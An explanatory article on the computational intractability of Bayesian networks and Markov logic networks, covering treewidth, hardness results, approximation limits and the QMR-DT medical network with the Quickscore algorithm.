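# Why Bayesian Networks and Markov Logic Networks Become Intractable as the Number of Possible Events Grows

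## Events, possible worlds and graphical models

A probabilistic graphical model is a mathematical description of many uncertain events and how they depend on one another. It has a graph, in which lines or arrows join events that depend directly on each other, and a set of numbers that express how strong those dependencies are. Researchers created these models in the late 1980s, and *A survey on independence-based Markov networks learning* (Schlüter, 2011) lists later uses, including detecting heart disease, studying interactions among genes and restoring images. Bayesian networks express dependence with arrows, for example from a disease to its symptoms. Markov logic networks, which came later, express it with general rules, such as "smoking causes cancer", that each have a weight.

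Bayesian networks and Markov logic networks define a probability for every combination of events, so in principle they can answer any question about those events. But the amount of computation can grow so fast with the number of events that no computer can finish it, and the model is then called "intractable".

### The full joint table

An event is something that may or may not be the case, such as a fire in a building, so a true-or-false variable can represent it. A possible world is one complete assignment of true or false to every event. Two events give four worlds, three give eight, and n events give 2ⁿ. A joint distribution assigns a probability to each world, and these probabilities add up to 1.

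The most direct way to write down a joint distribution is a table with one row per world. Any question can then be answered by addition. For example, the probability of a fire is the sum of the probabilities in all the rows where there is a fire. But a table for 30 events needs 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, or about 1.07 billion (the last row follows from the others because the total is 1). At four bytes each, they take up about 4.3 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold. A table for 60 events would need more than four million terabytes.

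The probabilities are hard to obtain as well as to store. Koller and Friedman's textbook chapter *The Bayesian Network Representation* says that no human expert could supply so many tiny values, and that estimating them would take unreasonable amounts of data. With 30 events, a million records would leave more than 99.9 per cent of the rows without an example.

### Bayesian networks

The chain rule of probability allows anyone to break a joint distribution into steps. Put the events in some order, and the probability of a world is the probability of the first value, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This alone saves nothing, since the last step needs a number for every combination of all the earlier events. The saving comes when most of the earlier events make no difference once a few of them are known.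 Those few are the event's parents, and a Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles, with arrows running from parents to children, together with a probability table for each event given its parents. It defines the joint distribution as

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

The *Belief Networks* section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook gives a small example about a fire alarm. Fire or tampering can set off the alarm, the alarm makes people leave the building, and a man named Sam, who is not fully reliable, reports whether they are leaving.

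| Event | Parents | Probability that the event is true |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | none | 0.02 |
| Fire | none | 0.01 |
| Alarm | Fire, Tampering | 0.5 with both; 0.99 with fire only; 0.85 with tampering only; 0.0001 with neither |
| Smoke | Fire | 0.9 with fire; 0.01 without |
| Leaving | Alarm | 0.88 with alarm; 0.001 without |
| Report | Leaving | 0.75 if people are leaving; 0.01 if not |

These 12 numbers replace the 63 that a full table for six events would need. The world with a fire, no tampering, and the other four events true has probability 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.88 × 0.75, or about 0.0058.

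If each of 30 events has at most three parents, each table has at most 2³ = 8 entries and the network has at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers. (The exact ceiling is 223, because the first three events in the order cannot have three predecessors.) With up to five parents each, the bound rises to 960, the figure in Russell and Norvig's chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning*. The exponential growth is in the size of a single event's table as the number of its parents increases.

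The number of parents an event needs depends partly on the order in which the modeller adds events. Russell and Norvig show this with a burglar alarm network of five events. The network needs 10 numbers if the modeller adds causes before effects, 13 in one order that starts from the effects, and 31 in a worse order, which is as many as the full table needs. All three networks can represent the same distribution.

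### Markov networks and Markov logic

Some dependence has no natural direction. Two friends may influence each other's smoking, and an arrow from one to the other would be arbitrary. A Markov network therefore uses an undirected graph. In place of conditional probabilities it has potential functions, each of which gives a non-negative number to every combination of values in a small group of connected events. The weight of a world is the product of these numbers, and a weight is not yet a probability, since nothing makes the weights add up to 1. To turn one into the other, one divides by the partition function Z, the sum of the weights of all worlds:

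P(world) = weight(world) / Z.

A Bayesian network needs no division by Z, because its tables already hold probabilities. In a Markov network, Z is a sum of 2ⁿ terms, and much of the difficulty with these models is computing Z without adding those terms one by one.

In *Markov logic networks*, Richardson and Domingos (2006) proposed a compact way to specify very large Markov networks. A Markov logic network is a set of formulas in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", each with a real number as its weight. Together with a domain (a finite set of individuals), it defines a Markov network. Every predicate applied to individuals, such as Smokes(Anna), becomes an event. Every formula becomes a set of groundings, one for each way of putting individuals in place of its variables. The weight of a world is exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight of formula i and nᵢ is the number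 of its groundings that are true in that world.

One of their example rules is that smoking causes cancer, Smokes(x) ⇒ Cancer(x), with weight 1.5. In logic an "if … then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second false, so the rule amounts to "x does not smoke, or x has cancer". For Anna, Bob and Chris it gives three ground clauses:

- ¬Smokes(Anna) ∨ Cancer(Anna)
- ¬Smokes(Bob) ∨ Cancer(Bob)
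- ¬Smokes(Chris) ∨ Cancer(Chris)

The six events give 64 possible worlds. Suppose that Anna smokes and has cancer, Bob smokes and does not have cancer, and Chris neither smokes nor has cancer. Bob's clause is false and the other two are true, so the weight of this world is exp(1.5 × 2) ≈ 20.1. If Bob also had cancer, the weight would be exp(4.5) ≈ 90.0. A world that breaks the rule is less probable but still possible, whereas in ordinary logic a single exception would rule it out.

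Here Z is easy to find. Each person has four combinations of smoking and cancer. Three satisfy the clause and one does not, so together they contribute 3·exp(1.5) + 1 ≈ 14.4. Domingos and Lowd (2019) derive this sum for a single individual in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*. Because the three clauses share no events, Z for three people is the cube of this sum, about 3,014, and the first world above has probability 20.1 / 3,014 ≈ 0.007.

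Rules that link individuals are harder to split into independent parts because their ground clauses share events. "Friends of friends are friends" has three variables, so it yields 27 ground clauses for three people and a billion for 1,000, as *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) points out.

### Three kinds of query

A marginal query is a request for the probability of an event when nothing has been observed. In the fire network, the marginal probability of a report is 0.028. Computing it naively means summing the probabilities of the 32 worlds in which Sam reports people leaving. With 30 events, the sum would have about 537 million terms.

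A conditional query adds evidence. Once Sam reports, the probability of fire rises from 0.01 to 0.23 and that of tampering from 0.02 to 0.40. If there is also smoke, the probability of fire rises to 0.96 and that of tampering falls to 0.03, because the fire now accounts for the report. Domingos and Lowd express a conditional probability in a Markov network as a ratio of two partition functions. The numerator is restricted to worlds that match both the query and the evidence, and the denominator to worlds that match the evidence. For the smoking rule, the probability that Anna has cancer if she smokes is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82.

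The third kind is a search, often called MAP (maximum a posteriori), for the most probable world that fits the evidence. This world can differ from the one obtained by choosing the likelier value of each event separately. Given only Sam's report, tampering is more likely false than true, yet the most probable world has tampering, an alarm, people leaving and no fire or smoke, with a probability of about 0.39. Choosing separately gives a world in which the alarm sounds without tampering or fire, with a probability of about 0.002.

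### What NP-hard and #P-hard mean

NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed Sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem in NP has a fast method. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that the question was still open in late November 2026 and that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

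A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Counting solutions can be much harder than finding one. For Horn formulas, a restricted class common in logic programming, deciding whether a solution exists takes linear time, but Roth proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993) that counting the solutions is intractable.

Related evidence came in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the conjecture as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a function of a matrix that is #P-hard to compute. The proofs show that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent if its size is polynomial in the size of the matrix. They do not settle P versus NP.

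Queries on Bayesian networks are also this hard because a network can encode a logical formula. Each of the formula's n variables becomes an event with probability ½. Each clause becomes an event whose table of zeros and ones makes it true exactly when the clause is satisfied, and a chain of "and" events joins the clauses. The last event then has probability (number of solutions) / 2ⁿ. Deciding whether this probability is above zero settles whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard question, and multiplying its exact value by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference is NP-hard in essentially these terms, and adds that Paul Dagum and Michael Luby later proved that approximate inference is NP-hard too.

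All these results describe worst cases. If P and NP differ, no method is fast on every network, but inference on a particular network may still be fast. Domingos and Lowd note that exact inference takes polynomial time when the graph is a tree or close to one. Dagum and Luby also found a fast randomised approximation for networks whose conditional probabilities do not vary too widely, but the zeros and ones in the encoding above violate that condition.

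### Three costs under one word

"Intractable" can mean that a model is too hard to write down, to learn from data, or to query, and a model can be tractable in one respect but not another. For example, a network that encodes a formula with three variables per clause has no table with more than eight entries, so it is short to write but, in the worst case, infeasible to query. Shimony's *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* showed that finding the most probable world is NP-hard even when the size of the written model is only linear in the number of variables.

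If the graph of a Bayesian network is known and the data record every event, we can learn the probability tables by counting cases, but each parent added to an event doubles the number of rows in its table that need examples. If the graph is unknown, learning also requires searching for it.

The weights in a Markov logic network are hard to work with because they do not correspond one to one with frequencies. The smoking rule in the example was meant to describe only what follows from smoking, but it also lowers the probability that Anna smokes to 0.38, because one of the two combinations in which she smokes breaks the rule and neither of the combinations in which she does not smoke breaks it. The standard way to fit a weight is to compare the number of true groundings in the data with the number the model predicts, adjust the weight, and repeat. Computing the predicted number requires a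 query over all worlds. Domingos and Lowd report that even approximating it tends to take too much computation or be too inaccurate when the aim is to model every event. A common substitute, pseudo-likelihood, uses the probability of each event given all the others. This avoids the partition function but can give poor results where conclusions depend on long chains of inference.

Adding events does not by itself make a model intractable. A thousand independent coin tosses have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ worlds, but a thousand probabilities specify the model, and the probability of any one world is a single product. Adding a fourth person to the smoking example raises the number of worlds from 64 to 256 and requires one more multiplication by 14.4. Adding any number of further consequences of people leaving to the fire network would not change the work needed to find the probability of fire given a report, because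 the probabilities of unobserved consequences sum to 1 and drop out of the calculation. Tractability depends on how the events are connected, and for standard exact methods the relevant property of the graph is its treewidth.

### Embeddings

Embeddings handle large numbers of events differently, by representing each event with a learned vector or region of fixed size. A fixed formula computes probabilities or scores from these, so nobody has to draw a graph or fill in tables. For instance, Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*, represent each event as a box defined by two vectors. If each vector had 50 entries, an event would need 100 numbers however many others it was related to, and 100,000 events would need ten million. They see the method's large advantage over searching for a graph as its ability to scale to hundreds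 of thousands of events or more. So few numbers cannot reproduce every joint distribution over 2ⁿ worlds, a limit that embeddings share with any Bayesian network whose events have few parents.

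## A chain and a grid: how the pattern of dependence sets the cost

Two models with the same number of events can differ enormously in how much computation a query takes. One Bayesian network might model rain on 1,024 successive days, with each day's weather depending only on the day before. Its graph is a chain. Another might model a plant disease that the wind carries south and east across a field of 32 by 32 plots, which also gives 1,024 events. Each plot's infection depends on the plots directly to its north and west, so the graph is a grid. Both models have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible worlds, but the chain can be specified with only 2,047 probabilities and the grid with only 3,969.

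### Variable elimination on a chain

Variable elimination is a simple method of exact inference that removes events one at a time. To remove an event, we multiply all the tables that include it and add up the results for its two values. This leaves a new table over the event's neighbours.

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.2 on day 1, 0.7 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry one. We want the probability of rain on day 4. Removing day 1 gives 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30 for rain on day 2. Removing day 2 gives 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.35 for day 3, and removing day 3 gives 0.375 for day 4. The naive method instead adds the probabilities of the eight worlds in which it rains on day 4. For day 1,024, the naive sum has about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ terms, while elimination takes 1,023 steps of four multiplications and two additions each.

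Starting in the middle takes little more work. Eliminating day 2 first creates a table of four entries over its neighbours, days 1 and 3. In a chain, no elimination order creates a larger table than that.

### The same method on a grid

Suppose a smaller field has nine plots, lettered A to I row by row from the north-west corner, and we want the probability that plot I is infected. Plot A appears in its own table and in those of B and D, so removing it leaves a table over B and D. No arrow joins B and D, but the calculation must now treat them jointly because A affects both.

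| Plot removed | Plots in the new table | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | 4 |
| B | C, D, E | 8 |
| C | D, E, F | 8 |
| D | E, F, G | 8 |
| E | F, G, H | 8 |
| F | G, H, I | 8 |
| G | H, I | 4 |
| H | I | 2 |

For most of the calculation, the table covers a front of three plots that stretches across the field. In the full field the front is 32 plots wide, so its table has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, entries. At eight bytes each, they fill 34 gigabytes, and the whole calculation takes at least eight trillion multiplications, which a large server can handle. With 64 plots on each side, or 4,096 in all, the table would have 2⁶⁴ entries and fill about 148 million terabytes. A chain of 4,096 events takes only four times as long as the chain of 1,024.

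The order of removal also affects the size of the tables. Removing the central plot E first would put six plots (B, C, D, F, G and H) into one table of 64 entries. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, but simple rules often work well, such as always removing the event that gives the smallest new table. In the 32 by 32 field, even the best order produces a table of at least 2³² entries.

### Moralisation and treewidth

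An event's table in a Bayesian network also covers its parents, so parents of the same event share a table even if no arrow joins them. To show these connections in the graph, moralisation links every pair of parents of the same event and then drops the arrowheads. In the field it adds diagonal links, such as the one between B and D, and in the fire network of the previous section it links fire and tampering.

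A tree decomposition of the resulting graph puts its events into overlapping groups, called bags, and connects the bags in a tree. Every event must be in some bag, and any two linked events must be together in at least one. The bags that contain a given event must form a connected part of the tree. For the chain, the bags can be {day 1, day 2}, {day 2, day 3} and so on. For the nine plots, each elimination step gives a bag containing the removed plot and the plots in the new table. The first three bags are {A, B, D}, {B, C, D, E} and {C, D, E, F}.

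The width of a decomposition is one less than the size of its largest bag, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. The treewidth is 1 for the chain, 2 for the fire network, 3 for the nine plots and 32 for the full field. With n true-or-false events, treewidth w and a good order, variable elimination takes time roughly proportional to n × 2ʷ⁺¹, which is linear in the number of events and exponential in the treewidth. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, trace this result to an algorithm that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988.

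Finding a decomposition adds little difficulty when the treewidth w is small. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) cites an algorithm that finds one of width 4w + 1 in time proportional to w × 3³ʷ × n².

People who build networks often follow a simpler guideline and limit the number of parents of each event, as Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag report in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010). This limit is necessary but not enough to keep the treewidth low. An event with 20 parents forms a fully linked group of 21 with them, so the treewidth is at least 20. But no plot in the field has more than two parents, and the treewidth still grows with the length of the field's side.

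### Could a better algorithm avoid the cost?

Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference is NP-hard applies to every algorithm, not only variable elimination. Later results showed that computing a probability is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to a formula and, up to simple arithmetic, no harder. They also showed that deciding whether a probability exceeds a given threshold is complete for the class PP. A typical PP problem is deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula, which is equivalent to deciding whether the last event's probability exceeds ½ in the encoding described in the previous section.

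*Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, by Kwisthout and de Campos, states that the threshold question remains PP-complete when there is no evidence, and also when each variable has only a few possible values. It can be solved in polynomial time when the treewidth has a fixed bound.

### What approximation can guarantee

When an approximate answer is good enough, the difficulty depends on the query and the kind of error allowed. An absolute guarantee keeps the answer within ε of the true probability p. A relative guarantee keeps it between p / (1 + ε) and p × (1 + ε), which is much stricter when p is tiny.

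Sampling is enough for a marginal query with an absolute guarantee, as Kwisthout explains in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016). We draw a value for each event after its parents, repeat this to get many worlds, and count how often the queried event is true. By Chebyshev's inequality, 50,000 sampled worlds give an estimate within 0.01 of the true probability at least 95 per cent of the time. For the field of 1,024 plots, that means about 51 million draws, whatever the treewidth. A relative guarantee is NP-hard even for marginal queries, because it requires distinguishing a probability of zero from a very small one, which is already NP-hard.

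Guaranteeing a small absolute error also becomes hard when some events have been observed. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an absolute error below ½ for conditional probabilities. Always answering ½ gives an error of at most ½, so doing better is NP-hard in the worst case. The result holds even with one observed event and at most three parents per event.

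This is because such an approximation could be used to find solutions to formulas. We can encode a formula in a network and ask for the probability that its first variable is true, given that the formula is satisfied. If the formula has a solution and the estimate is at least ½, the true probability is above zero, so some solution makes that variable true. If the estimate is below ½, the true probability is below one, so some solution makes it false. We fix the variable to that value and move on to the next, which gives a complete assignment after one query per variable. We can then quickly check whether the assignment satisfies the formula. If it does not, the formula has no solution. Huggins explains that even a randomised algorithm that succeeded with high probability would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP.

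Sampling fails on such networks because the evidence is very improbable. The simplest method discards every sampled world that contradicts the evidence. If the evidence has probability one in a million, a million samples yield on average one usable world. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) presents a method that avoids this problem and is fast on networks without extreme conditional probabilities. Kwisthout points out that its efficiency also depends on few events being observed. These conditions have little to do with treewidth, so a network can be hard for exact methods and easy for approximate ones.

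### Treewidth and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness means that some networks are hard, but not necessarily because of high treewidth. Kwisthout and his co-authors tried to show that high treewidth is the cause, using an argument about constraint satisfaction. In a constraint satisfaction problem, each variable takes one value from a set, and each constraint lists the pairs of values that two variables may take together. Known algorithms for this problem also slow down as treewidth grows. *Can You Beat Treewidth?* (Marx, 2010) proves that no algorithm can do significantly better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 1, 3-SAT with n variables takes time of at least order cⁿ in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula with three variables per clause has a solution.

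A constraint problem can be turned into a Bayesian network much as the previous section did with a formula. Each constraint takes the place of a clause and becomes an event with two parents. This event is true exactly when the parents' values form an allowed pair. The last "and" event then has a probability above zero exactly when the problem has a solution.

In the worked example, four variables can each take the value a, b or c, and there are four constraints. Three of the 81 assignments satisfy all four constraints, so the last event has probability 3/81, or about 0.037.

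If a single "and" event had all the constraints as parents, moralisation would link them all to one another and could greatly increase the treewidth. Even a balanced tree of "and" events can increase it this way. Kwisthout and colleagues therefore arrange the "and" events along a tree decomposition, one for each bag, which raises the treewidth by at most three. A fast inference algorithm for networks of high treewidth would then also solve constraint problems of high treewidth quickly. They concluded that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm performs inference on arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time. More precisely, the running time must contain a power of the network's size whose exponent grows at least about as fast as w / log w, where w is the treewidth.

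The hypothesis turned out to be false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had independently refuted it (Voss, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, 2026). The 2010 theorem is still valid as an "if … then" statement, but it no longer rules out any algorithm. Little has changed in practice, because Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) also notes that the refutation does not establish P = NP.

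The translation from constraints to networks does not depend on the hypothesis, so it can also carry other hardness results over to networks. *Can You Link Up With Treewidth?* (Curticapean, Döring and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler proof of Marx's bound and a version for counting solutions. The counting version assumes only that counting the solutions of 3-SAT formulas takes exponential time. A fast way to decide whether a solution exists need not give a fast way to count solutions, so the refutation does not by itself disprove this weaker assumption. Exact inference can count solutions, so the w / log w bound still holds for it if counting takes exponential time. Whether the logarithm can be removed from the bound is an open question.

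An older argument needs no exponential-time assumption. Marx's proof requires variables with an unlimited number of values, but Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2008), studied Markov networks of true-or-false events. They asked whether any family of graphs with growing treewidth allows fast inference, whatever numbers the tables contain.

The argument starts from planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines and on which inference is NP-hard. Deleting events and links and merging linked events can turn a large enough grid into any planar graph. The same operations can turn any graph of large enough treewidth into such a grid. Suitable tables have the same effect as each of these operations. A table of ones makes a link irrelevant, and a table that gives zero weight to disagreement forces two linked events to take the same value.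 A fast algorithm for any such family of graphs would therefore also solve the hard planar problems.

The proof assumes a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP, which also rules out fast algorithms that receive a hint for each input size. It also relied on a conjecture about how large a grid a given treewidth guarantees, which Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy later proved. Under the first assumption, then, limiting treewidth is the only restriction on the graph alone that guarantees polynomial-time inference for all tables. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also derived exponential lower bounds, but these depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

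### Memory and the cost of each extra unit of treewidth

Other recent work studies how much memory inference needs. Adding up worlds one by one takes little memory but an enormous amount of time. Variable elimination is much faster at low treewidth, but it must store large tables. Bodlaender and colleagues measured a network by the number of values a sampler must store at once while drawing a world, if it discards each event's value after drawing all of that event's children. The number is 1 for the chain and 32 for the field.

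They showed that, for this measure, deciding whether a probability is above zero is complete for the class XNLP. Pilipczuk and Wrochna have conjectured, in effect, that no deterministic algorithm for such a problem can keep both its time to a power of the input size, where the exponent may depend on the measure, and its memory to a fixed power of the input size times some function of the measure. *On the Complexity of Problems on Tree-structured Graphs* (2022) derives the same consequence for constraint satisfaction measured by treewidth, and the translation into Bayesian networks extends it to inference. These results allow variables with any number of values, so they do not rule out elimination using modest memory on true-or-false events at low treewidth.

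The number of values matters even when there are few variables. Bodlaender and colleagues encode the search for k mutually linked points in a graph as a network. Each of k variables has the graph's points as its possible values, and further events represent whether the chosen points are linked. With ten such variables and 1,000 points, there are 10³⁰ combinations of values.

For true-or-false events, each extra unit of treewidth doubles the time elimination takes. If a hypothesis called the treewidth-SETH is true, no algorithm can avoid this doubling. The hypothesis states that, for any ε > 0, no algorithm running in time (2 − ε)ʷ, times a fixed power of the formula's size, can decide whether formulas of treewidth w have solutions. A network can encode a formula with only a small increase in treewidth, so the same limit would apply to inference.

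*k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH* (2025) derives this hypothesis from the presumed difficulty of finding k numbers in a list that add up to a target. This support is useful now that the Exponential Time Hypothesis has been refuted, because it does not rest on an assumption about formulas. *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (2026) uses the treewidth-SETH to prove lower bounds for problems in which each combination of values has a cost. Finding the most probable world of a Markov network is such a problem, with the negative logarithm of each potential as the cost.

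### Easy networks with high treewidth

All these limits apply to algorithms that must accept any tables, but particular tables can make inference easy even at high treewidth. One well-known example is the Ising model from physics, a Markov network in which the potential of each link depends only on whether its two events agree. If the graph is planar and there is no external field, meaning that no event favours one value by itself, an algorithm can compute the partition function in polynomial time. The method, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues credit to a 1966 paper by Fisher, rewrites the sum over worlds as a count of ways to pair up the points of another planar graph, and computes that count with a determinant. For a 32 by 32 grid, it uses a matrix of several thousand rows instead of a table of 4.3 billion entries. An external field generally breaks the method.

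Regular tables can also help when an event has many parents. In *Bayesian Inference in Treewidth-Bounded Graphical Models Without Indegree Constraints*, Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues studied tables in which an event's probability depends only on how many of its parents are true. With 20 parents, such a table needs 21 numbers, while a full one needs 1,048,576. If the parents are independent, an algorithm can process them one at a time and keep only the distribution of how many are true so far.

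Rosenkrantz and colleagues showed that inference with such tables takes polynomial time if the original graph, before moralisation, has bounded treewidth. A short description of the table does not guarantee polynomial time, however. If a formula can define the table, an event with n independent parents can be true exactly when the parents' values satisfy the formula, and computing its probability again requires counting the formula's solutions. Noisy-OR tables and probabilistic circuits also exploit structure that the graph does not show. Noisy-OR is a compact kind of table common in medical networks, and probabilistic circuits restrict a model to sums and products that a computer can evaluate in one pass.

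Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan developed variational approximations for a large medical network. In response to the hardness results, they argued that approximation often works where exact inference does not. The hardness proofs rely on networks built to encode difficult formulas, and a network of diseases and symptoms may not resemble them.

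## The QMR-DT network: 600 diseases and 4,000 findings

QMR-DT, the network in Jaakkola and Jordan's *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (1999), is a Bayesian network for diagnosis in internal medicine. Its contents come from Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program that researchers at the University of Pittsburgh built to help physicians with difficult cases. QMR ranked diseases with rules of thumb, and in the late 1980s a group at Stanford converted it into a network of probabilities. "DT" stands for "decision-theoretic".

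The usual round figures for the network are 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. A finding is a symptom, a physical sign, a test result or a fact from the patient's history. The version in Shwe and Cooper's *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply Connected Belief Network* (1991) has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows, so on average a disease has arrows to 76 findings and a finding has ten possible causes.

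### Two layers of events

The diseases form one layer and the findings another, and every arrow runs from a disease to a finding. This graph implies that diseases are independent of each other before anyone observes a finding, and that findings are independent of each other once we know which diseases the patient has. Each disease and each finding is either present or absent, and a patient can have any combination of diseases.

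These assumptions are medically doubtful, as Heckerman (1989) acknowledged in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*. Some diseases cause others, and many vary in severity. Some findings cause diseases, as when a history of alcoholism leads to cirrhosis.

Shwe and Cooper's group took the prior probability of each disease from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. Each of the network's 40,740 arrows has one of five probabilities. QMR already had five grades for how often a disease produces a finding, and Randy Miller, one of its main developers, assigned the grades probabilities of 0.025, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.985.

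### Noisy-OR tables

A finding with 100 possible causes would need a table of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, rows. QMR-DT avoids this with a noisy-OR table, which rests on one further assumption: each disease that is present gets its own independent chance to cause the finding. The finding is absent only if every one of them fails. If qⱼ is the probability that disease j alone would cause the finding, then

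P(finding absent | diseases) = (1 − q₀) × the product of (1 − qⱼ) over the diseases present.

The number q₀ is the "leak", the probability that something outside the model causes the finding. With 100 possible causes, we need 100 values of qⱼ and one leak, or 101 numbers in place of 1.3 × 10³⁰. The whole network needs 534 priors, 40,740 values for the arrows and at most 4,040 leaks, for a total of at most 45,314 numbers.

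The noisy-OR form is compact, but it assumes that an additional disease never makes a finding less likely. If one disease raises a patient's temperature and another lowers it, a noisy-OR table for fever cannot represent the second effect.

### Why exact inference stays hard

The task is to compute the probability of each disease given the findings a physician has recorded. Doing this by adding up worlds means summing over 2⁵³⁴ combinations of diseases. Shwe and Cooper calculated that a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to compute only part of this sum.

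Shwe and Cooper rejected the assumption that a patient has only one disease, because patients in internal medicine often have several at once. The assumption would have made the calculation easy, since there would be 534 cases to compare instead of 2⁵³⁴.

Variable elimination and similar methods need less computation than adding up worlds, but still too much. Unobserved findings drop out, but moralisation links all the possible causes of each observed finding, and these groups overlap. Jaakkola and Jordan measured the largest clique, a group of events all linked to one another, in 48 difficult diagnostic cases from clinicopathological conferences. Its median size was 151.5, and a table over that many events has about 4 × 10⁴⁵ entries. Noisy-OR does not reduce this number, because general methods build cliques from the graph alone and make no use of regularity in the tables.

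### Quickscore

Heckerman's algorithm, Quickscore, does use the regularity. Its starting point is that absent findings are easy to handle. Suppose that disease i has prior probability pᵢ and would alone cause a certain finding with probability qᵢ, and that there is no leak. For each combination of diseases, the probability that the finding is absent is a product with one factor per disease. The prior probability of the combination is also such a product. A sum of these products over all combinations equals a single product of small sums:

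P(finding absent) = [p₁(1 − q₁) + (1 − p₁)] × … × [pₙ(1 − qₙ) + (1 − pₙ)].

Each bracket adds the probability that one disease is present but fails to cause the finding to the probability that the disease is absent. With 534 diseases, 534 brackets replace 2⁵³⁴ terms. If several findings are absent, we multiply the first part of each bracket by (1 − q) for each one, and the number of brackets stays the same.

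A finding that is present spoils this pattern. Its probability is 1 minus the product of the failures, and this difference does not split into one factor per disease. Quickscore therefore multiplies the differences out. For two findings, this gives

P(both present) = 1 − P(1 absent) − P(2 absent) + P(both absent),

and each term on the right is easy to compute. A third positive finding would turn each of these four terms into two, one without the new finding and one with it absent, which makes eight. With m positive findings there are 2ᵐ terms.

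In a small example, two diseases have priors of 0.1 and 0.2. Disease 1 causes finding 1 with probability 0.8 and finding 2 with probability 0.5. Disease 2 causes them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. There is no leak.

| Findings taken as absent | Bracket for disease 1 | Bracket for disease 2 | Product | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | + |
| Finding 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.92 | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 = 0.94 | 0.8648 | − |
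| Finding 2 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.95 | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 0.88 | 0.8360 | − |
| Both | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.91 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 0.856 | 0.77896 | + |

The probability that both findings are present is 1 − 0.8648 − 0.8360 + 0.77896 = 0.07816.

To get the posterior probability of disease 1, we repeat the sum but keep only the part of disease 1's bracket in which the disease is present. This gives 0.1 − 0.02 × 0.94 − 0.05 × 0.88 + 0.01 × 0.856 = 0.04576. Dividing by the full sum, 0.07816, gives a posterior of about 0.585. (Heckerman describes this step as setting the disease's prior to 1, in which case the result must be multiplied by the true prior, here 0.1.) The posterior of disease 2 is about 0.591. The two posteriors add up to more than 1 because the patient may have both diseases.

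If finding 2 were absent instead, only the last two rows would remain, with their signs reversed. The probability of the findings would be 0.8360 − 0.77896 = 0.05704. The probability of disease 1 would rise to about 0.621, because finding 2 is more typical of disease 2.

### From two positive findings to 61

Quickscore's running time is proportional to the number of diseases times the number of negative findings times 2ᵐ, where m is the number of positive findings. On a Macintosh II, Heckerman could usually score a case with nine positive findings in less than a minute. A quarter of the 400 cases in the QMR team's library took 15 minutes or less each.

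The conference cases are much harder, with a median of 36 positive findings (69 billion terms) and a maximum of 61 (2.3 × 10¹⁸ terms). Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. This average is probably not a plain mean over the 48 cases, because the longest cases would dominate it. Jaakkola and Jordan's timings on easier cases imply more than a month for 36 positive findings, about 50 years for 45, and over three million years for 61.

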